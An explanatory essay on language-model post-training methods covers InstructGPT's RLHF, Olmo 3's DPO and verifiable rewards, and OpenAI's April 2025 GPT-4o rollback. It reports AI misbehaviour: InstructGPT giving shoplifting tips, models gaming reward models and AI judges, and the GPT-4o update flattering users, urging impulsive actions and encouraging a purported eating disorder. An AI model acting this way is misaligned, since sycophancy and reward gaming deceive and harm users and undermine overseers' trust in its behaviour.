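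If nine answers to a prompt are ranked, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model was trained on each answer so many times that it overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this and also saved computation.

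### Reinforcement learning

Once the reward model exists, the third step can run without people. The model receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI repeated this for 256,000 answers, or about eight for each prompt. The training maximises

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π_RL(z)

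Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r(x, y) is the reward. π_RL(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the supervised model from before this step. The last term uses passages z from GPT-3's pre-training text. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

With the reward alone, the model would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, mostly written by the supervised models, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. The second term, the KL penalty, discourages this drift by lowering the total score. Suppose the new model gives an answer 22,000 times the probability that the supervised model gave it. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The change improves the total score only if it raises the reward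 by more than 0.2, which would shift the predicted chance that people prefer the answer from 50% to 55%. The penalty is therefore quite weak for any one answer, but it adds up over a long text. In a 100-token answer, making each token only about 10% more probable is enough to reach a factor of 22,000.

Stiennon and colleagues also justify the penalty as a way to keep the model's answers varied. Without it, training could narrow the model to one safe style of answer. They also found that if they optimised too hard, the reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less. For InstructGPT, labellers gave low ratings to models trained with β at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Maximising the reward minus the KL penalty has an exact mathematical solution, which later methods use to do without a reward model.

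The last term of the objective stops the model from losing abilities that the labellers never tested. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at several tasks, including translation and reading comprehension, so OpenAI mixed in next-token prediction on pre-training text, with eight passages for every answer in the reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty could not replace this term. In a test on the smallest model, OpenAI raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on reading tests still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

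### PPO's clipped update

Training the model towards this objective requires a rule for changing its weights. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). PPO limits how much the model can gain by changing its behaviour in response to a single batch of answers.

For each token in an answer, PPO computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It also estimates an advantage A, which is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse. The expectation comes from a separate network that predicts the reward. The software then maximises the average of

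min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range is moved to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the value that OpenAI used, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 before the update and has an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a value of 1.2. Raising it to 0.20 gives a ratio of 2, but the clipped value is still 1.2, so there is no benefit in going past 0.12. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability below 0.08 likewise brings no further benefit. The "min" matters when an update moves the probability the wrong way. If the probability of this bad token rose to 0.20, the formula would use the lower value, −2, instead of the clipped −1.2, so training would still push the probability back down at full strength.

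The limit is necessary because developers want several updates from each batch of answers, which take a lot of computation to generate. InstructGPT's batches held 512 answers, divided into eight groups with one update each. By the eighth group, the model had changed seven times since it wrote the answers, so they were no longer quite a fair sample of its behaviour. Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. With no limit it averaged −0.39, which is worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

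PPO clips changes measured against the model that generated the current batch, so small changes could still add up to a very different model over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty discourages this drift because it always measures distance from the same supervised model. Researchers are still revising PPO's rule, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the formula above.

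### Forty labellers and a small amount of compute

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them partly with a screening test. Candidates marked text as sensitive or not and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own choices. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts and asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

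Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of them, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most said they enjoyed the work and the pay was fair.

Fine-tuning InstructGPT took far less computation than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 (0.1% of that) and reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). These figures exclude the labellers' time.

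### What improved

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better with a prompt that shows it how to behave, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best prompt they found.

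Much of this came from the second and third steps. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only from demonstrations about 73% of the time. They also preferred it to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large collections of academic language tasks, 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of questions with short, checkable answers, while most customers wanted help with writing.

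The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training, but many customers had written their prompts for early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. InstructGPT's advantage therefore seems real, at least on the kinds of tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3, though by how much is less clear. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. But the results section, which relies on human evaluation, describes the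 improvement as "small but significant", and the smallest model did slightly worse than GPT-3. The smaller claim is safer because the automatic scores overstated the gains, as two colleagues thanked in the acknowledgements noticed.

The improvement in toxicity depended on the instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement.

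InstructGPT also followed dangerous requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered practical suggestions. During training, OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truth and harmlessness first, because it cared more about these.

The researchers call the loss of other abilities an "alignment tax". The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few examples. The middle column shows scores after reinforcement learning without the pre-training term.

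| Test | GPT-3 | Without pre-training term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pre-training text recovered most of what the model had lost, and InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The recovery was much less complete when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2.

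Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the feedback. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed several possibilities, though the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which taught the reward model to score hedging highly. InstructGPT also offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, probably because its training data contained few questions with false premises.

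### Whose preferences?

RLHF relies on the assumption that a small group's ratings can represent what people want. Two results seem to support this. Labellers whose ratings OpenAI had not used for training preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. OpenAI also divided its training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so they had not merely learned the habits of particular people.

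This is quite weak evidence about everyone else, because the new labellers came from the same two companies and did the same paid job. The experiment shows that one set of contractors can represent another, but not whether either can represent Brazilian farmers or teenagers, for example.

Even within this group, two training labellers gave the same verdict only 72.6% of the time, where random choices would give about 50% if there were no ties. The unscreened labellers agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce a group that agreed unusually often. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so it could not tell which of its training examples were controversial.

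Disagreement matters more than an error rate would suggest, because reinforcement learning amplifies the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a question and 40% prefer a long one. The reward model can represent this split correctly, with a reward gap of about 0.4. But reinforcement learning favours the answer with the highest reward instead of reproducing the split. If the two answers start out equally probable, a KL penalty with β at 0.02 is so weak that the best solution makes the short answer hundreds of millions of times as probable as the long one. Real training stops well before that point, but it moves the model in that direction, and the minority's preference largely disappears from the model's behaviour.

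Whether this is a problem depends on why people disagree. If some labellers are careless, following the majority removes their mistakes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can also come from ambiguous language or from different and equally legitimate values. It cites PRISM, a study in which the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries varied with the person and the context. It also cites more recent research in which the finished model's behaviour changed with who the labellers were and how their disagreement was treated. A single reward for each answer cannot represent these differences.

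*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether each choice expresses a preference at all. Someone choosing between two explanations of a trade dispute may have a firm view, a weak one that depends on how the question is worded, or none, but the labelling page records a choice in every case. If many choices are made without any preference, hiring a more representative group won't help, because there are no stable preferences behind those choices to represent. The argument is most convincing for subtle or unfamiliar questions. It is hard to believe that people had no real preference between InstructGPT's account of the moon landing and GPT-3's list of further exercises.

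Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for the labellers. They may extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public. Designers who want to extend their own judgment can overrule the labellers and should hire people who think as they do. If the labellers are there to represent the public, the designers need a random or representative sample of it, and high agreement among labellers is not necessarily a good sign, because members of the public disagree with each other.

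By this standard, InstructGPT's labellers mostly applied the researchers' judgment. OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with the researchers, wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. That is a reasonable way to build a product, but it doesn't justify describing the result as aligned with human values in general.

Ouyang and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, which includes themselves. Customers also shaped the result through their prompts, and these customers came disproportionately from the networks of OpenAI's employees, because the company had started its waiting list with them. The labellers could not ask customers what their prompts were for, so they had to guess. The researchers do not claim that any of these people are the right ones to decide. They say that no training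 process could match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest building models that can be adjusted to different groups, or giving more weight to a minority's ratings when a text particularly affects that minority. They admit that, with either approach, somebody would still have to decide which groups count and when.

This reply is honest about the experiment's limits and is a good defence of a research paper, but it is less satisfying as a defence of a default model that OpenAI offered to all its outside developers. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following the average labeller's preferences may often be undesirable, and that training on English instructions biases the model towards the values of English speakers.

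### Answers that raters cannot check

A representative group of labellers could still be wrong about facts. Choosing the correct one of two proofs or diagnoses takes expertise, unlike choosing the clearer of two bedtime stories. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This kept some bad judgments out of the data but left the reward model with little training data on difficult subjects, so it had to extrapolate from easier ones when customers asked about them.

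When people judge answers they can't check, they tend to rely on appearances. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists common errors in preference data, including a preference for fluent wrong answers and a tendency to find longer answers more helpful. A reward model trained on such choices gives high scores to confidence and length, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model's answers more confident and longer. Fact-checking and expert labellers help, but they make each comparison slower and more expensive, and for some questions no expert is available.

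The researchers anticipated this problem. Stiennon and colleagues observed that anyone can catch an inaccurate summary by reading the original article, but warned that the mistakes of more capable systems might be harder to spot. They suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate answers quickly and accurately. Ouyang and colleagues point to later OpenAI work on summarising whole books, where labellers cannot easily judge a summary without reading the book. They concede that working with current models does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but argue that researchers learn from it what works in practice. That argument is fair but limited. InstructGPT showed that ratings can teach a model to follow instructions when people can recognise a good answer, but its labellers tended to skip difficult questions, so it mostly did not test cases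 where people cannot.

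## Preference pairs and checkable answers: the fine-tuning of Olmo 3

A program can check some answers that human raters would struggle to mark, by comparing the result of a long calculation with the known solution or by running code to see whether it works. Since InstructGPT, developers have moved much of post-training to tasks like these, and they often get preference data from other language models instead of hired labellers. Ai2's Olmo 3 shows both changes in detail.

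Ai2 turned the base model into two main assistants. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and can use tools such as web search. Ai2 trained both with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Example answers from other models

Olmo 3 Instruct trained on 2.15 million prompts in supervised fine-tuning, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT. Other language models wrote most of the answers to Olmo's prompts. The reasoning in Think's training data came mainly from two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. When a program could check an answer, as with code, Ai2 kept the answer only if it passed.

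A model trained on other models' outputs can learn false things about itself. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed examples that mentioned other developers or a training cutoff. Otherwise, Olmo 3 might have given another model's cutoff as its own.

Ai2 started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter version, this raised the average score by 3.3 points without making the answers noticeably longer.

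### Deriving DPO

RLHF as OpenAI practised it needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. They start from the same goal as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, leaving out the term for pre-training text:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

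The notation is the same as for InstructGPT, with π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The best possible π has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective using π*:

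objective = β ln Z(x) − β × average of ln( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) )

Z(x) does not depend on π, so training can only change the last average. That average is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Suppose there are only two possible answers and β is 0.5:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
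| Reference probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| e^(reward/β) | 1 | 7.39 |
| Reference probability × e^(reward/β) | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| Optimal probability | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The products add up to 2.28, which is Z. Dividing B's product by Z gives B a probability of about 0.65, up from 0.20. The KL penalty keeps that probability from reaching 1, but with β at 0.1 it would be above 0.999.

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

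r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.59 for B and −0.41 for A. Adding β ln Z, which is 0.41, gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. Fortunately it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models depends only on the difference between two rewards. When the formula for r goes into that loss, Z cancels:

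loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β ln( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The developer needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to stored answers, so ordinary gradient descent is enough. In effect, an answer's reward is the increase in its log-probability since the start of training.

At the start π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. At the optimum in the example, the gap in favour of B is 1 and the loss on a pair that prefers B is 0.31. If people chose B 73% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at this gap. But if the data contain only one judgment, in favour of B, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. Too much training can then do harm. In Ai2's tests, scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on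 competition mathematics were still rising. The team therefore chose the number of pairs by experiment.

The size of each update depends on how badly the model ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate. In their experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

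DPO is convenient, but it learns from a fixed set of answers, so nobody judges the new kinds of answer that the model begins to write as it changes. Christiano and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they collected all their Pong judgments in advance. The answers used for Olmo 3 are even further from the model's own behaviour, because other models wrote them.

### Building pairs with a known gap

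The simplest way to get a preference pair without a labeller is to take one answer from a good model and one from a much worse model. Ai2 got this idea from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

Their clearest experiment used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers then trained it on answers with only two or three:

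| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model imitate its examples, so it wrote fewer headings. DPO trained it to write more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, and also shows that a model can exaggerate a difference in the preference data that nobody meant to teach.

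The gains in general quality were much smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, the larger model's average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it on its own answers alone lowered the average to 62.7. In a larger experiment, preference pairs from two small Qwen models worked about as well as Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 data, which was made with much larger models and cost about $10,000 in fees for GPT-4o to judge the answers.

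For Olmo 3, Ai2 took the preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 on ten tests. More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen 3 32B scored 83.2, well above the model in training, so this was not quite a case of learning from weak data. But preference pairs can still be useful when imitating the preferred answers has stopped helping.

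### AI judges

A model's size is only a rough guide to the quality of its answers, so for Instruct, Ai2 added pairs chosen by an AI judge. Several models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the answers. At first this worked no better than the data for Olmo 2. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the answers were all of such high quality that they differed too little to learn from. They then made sure that weak models always contributed an answer, and used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected half of each pair.

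| Preference data for a 7B Instruct model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| GPT-judged, first attempt | 55.4 |
| GPT-judged, with weak models and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

AI judges, like the reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' summarising experiments, tend to prefer longer answers. Large models also write more than small ones, so both kinds of pair taught Olmo 3 to be wordy. For chat prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered the mathematics scores after DPO, but the less wordy 7-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning, possibly because it could fit more reasoning into the 8,000 tokens it had for each answer.

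Nobody hired people to rank the answers in these pairs. Human preferences probably still affected the result through whatever feedback OpenAI and Alibaba used to train GPT-4.1 and Qwen, so it is hard to know whose preferences Olmo 3 learned.

### Rewards from a checker

Ai2's earlier recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), introduced the name RLVR for reinforcement learning in which a checking program replaces the reward model. For Olmo 3 the checks depend on the task:

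- In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one, allowing for different ways of writing it, and gives 1 or 0.
- Code has to pass a set of tests.
- For prompts with precise constraints, such as a word limit, small functions check whether the answer meets all of them.
- In general chat there is nothing to verify, so Qwen 3 32B acts as judge and gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against.

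Checking answers with a program removes much of the problem with raters who can't check an answer themselves, because a confident tone doesn't affect a comparison of numbers. But a mathematics checker tests only the final result, so it will reward a correct number reached by bad reasoning. Chat responses still depend on a fallible judge, and a model can learn to write responses that the judge rates highly whether or not they are good.

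The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the average reward of the group as the prediction. Olmo 3 writes eight answers per prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
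|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no wrong answers |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the software limits each update much as PPO does. A rare success or failure has a large effect. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ai2 discards such groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

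The original method, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This would raise the advantage of a correct answer from 0.875 to 2.65 if it were the only correct one out of eight, and from 0.5 to 1 if four were correct. Ai2 left the division out because it gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy.

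The team also dropped the KL penalty, which was essential to InstructGPT. They report that this did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation. The claim is plausible for mathematics and code, where a high reward usually means a correct answer, but less so for the chat prompts.

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training. Ai2 used about five times as much GPU capacity to generate text as to update the weights for the 32-billion-parameter version.

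### What each stage added

The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests how well a model follows precise constraints. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions and PopQA of short factual questions. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's chat answers with another model's.

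| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

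The largest gains were in mathematics and in following constraints, both of which the checkers reward. Instruct's AIME score rose sevenfold, though part of the gain may come from longer answers, since AIME scores tend to rise with length. Think had already learned to reason at length from QwQ and R1, so later stages could add less. Scores on factual questions moved much less and sometimes fell. Differences of a point or so mean little, particularly on AlpacaEval, where repeated runs of the same model typically vary by that much.

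DPO improved chat more than reinforcement learning did. Both models lost about 10 points on AlpacaEval in the last stage, so training on checkable answers seems to have weakened some of the qualities that the judge scores highly. Mixing tasks limits this loss. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, training on constraints alone lowered the AlpacaEval score, while the full mixture kept it high.

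The Think figures in the last column are for Olmo 3.1, which Ai2 trained by continuing the same reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training cost roughly $226,000. It raised the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 and the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1, and the scores had not fully levelled off when the team ran out of computing time.

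DPO and RLVR also seem to work better together than separately. On a subset of tests with the 7-billion-parameter Think model, SFT alone averaged 70.1. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO and then RLVR raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, so it is uncertain whether adding DPO helps more than adding RLVR.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

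In separate experiments called RL-Zero, Ai2 skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. The mathematics run used 13,300 problems, after the team removed those that the base model solved in all eight attempts. The model's AIME scores rose steeply over the first couple of hundred updates and then slowly, levelling off at about 50%.

Results like this can be misleading. In some earlier experiments with other models, training on rewards unrelated to answer quality raised test scores almost as much as training on real rewards, probably because the models had seen the test questions in pre-training and any reinforcement learning brought out the memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues checked for this by rewarding Olmo 3's answers at random. Its scores stayed flat or fell, so the gains from real rewards probably didn't come from memorisation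 alone.

The name RL-Zero is slightly misleading, however, because Olmo 3's mid-training had already included worked reasoning. When the team ran reinforcement learning on an early base model trained on too little of this material, its answers did not get longer, and it did not learn to check its work or go back and try another approach.

### How much depends on pre-training?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose more reliably among what it could already do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question with chess, where a program can judge every move and small models play well enough to be worth studying. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning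 written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the share of puzzles solved:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Models with a lower pre-training loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation reached 0.99 at the largest amounts of compute. Models pre-trained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in C.

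So a better base model starts reinforcement learning with a lead, and that lead grows at least until the test becomes too easy. When the budget was small, the best split put nearly all of it into pre-training. As the budget increased, the best share for reinforcement learning grew, rising from 5% to 32% for the smallest model compared.

Shen and colleagues also distinguish between solving a puzzle in one attempt (pass@1) and solving it at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but in the larger models pass@16 hardly moved and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already rated likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong top choice even more likely. Both sides of the disagreement are therefore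 partly right, and Olmo 3's results are consistent with this, since its RL-Zero mathematics run raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

Chess models with an 81-token vocabulary differ greatly from chatbots, so the percentages for dividing a budget should not be applied to chatbots. The researchers repeated the main test with a language model of 1 billion parameters, saving 14 versions trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the versions with longer pre-training again scored higher and improved faster. This test covered only one model and one subject, but together with Ai2's failed early base model, it is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning cannot make up for poor pre-training.

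### What people still do

Nobody was paid to rank answers for Olmo 3, but Ai2's report on the model, revised in 2026, describes other ways its training relied on human judgment. Ordinary users supplied many of the prompts, including about 300,000 in Instruct's supervised fine-tuning that came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. People had to read and edit these. One role-play character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times among some 58,000 candidate prompts for reinforcement learning, so the team limited every character to ten appearances. Subject experts wrote exam questions with reference answers, and Ai2's researchers decided what the checkers and judges should reward.

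Ai2 staff also chose between finished versions of the model by talking to them, in what they call "vibe tests". Limiting the length of answers lowered Instruct's benchmark scores, but the testers almost always preferred the more concise model, so Ai2 kept the limit.

Olmo 3 shows that a developer can now build a capable assistant without the forty labellers that InstructGPT needed. But it is one nonprofit's work, and we can't infer from it how many human comparisons companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still collect. In Coyne's terms, AI judges can replace labellers whose job is to extend the designers' judgment to more cases, but not labellers who are meant to represent the public, because the public has no say in how GPT-4.1 scores an answer.

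## When approval is optimised too far: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 without hired labellers, but companies with popular chatbots can also collect human judgments from their users. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under any answer. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

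### The release and the rollback

On 29 April, OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight on each reward shapes the finished model. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They concerned fresher data, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and user feedback, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down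 clicks.

The offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease, and released the update.

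The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which doesn't require retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI found that, besides complimenting people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave.

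OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle changes and let volunteers try some updates early. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI's account is a good source for what it changed, what its tests showed and when it acted, but the company was much less certain about the cause. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that each change "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

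Neither account reports the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the thumbs reward and measuring the difference, so it is plausible but unproven that users' clicks made ChatGPT sycophantic. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, calls the first explanation "paper thin". It also points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before April, so going back to the earlier version can't have removed the problem entirely.

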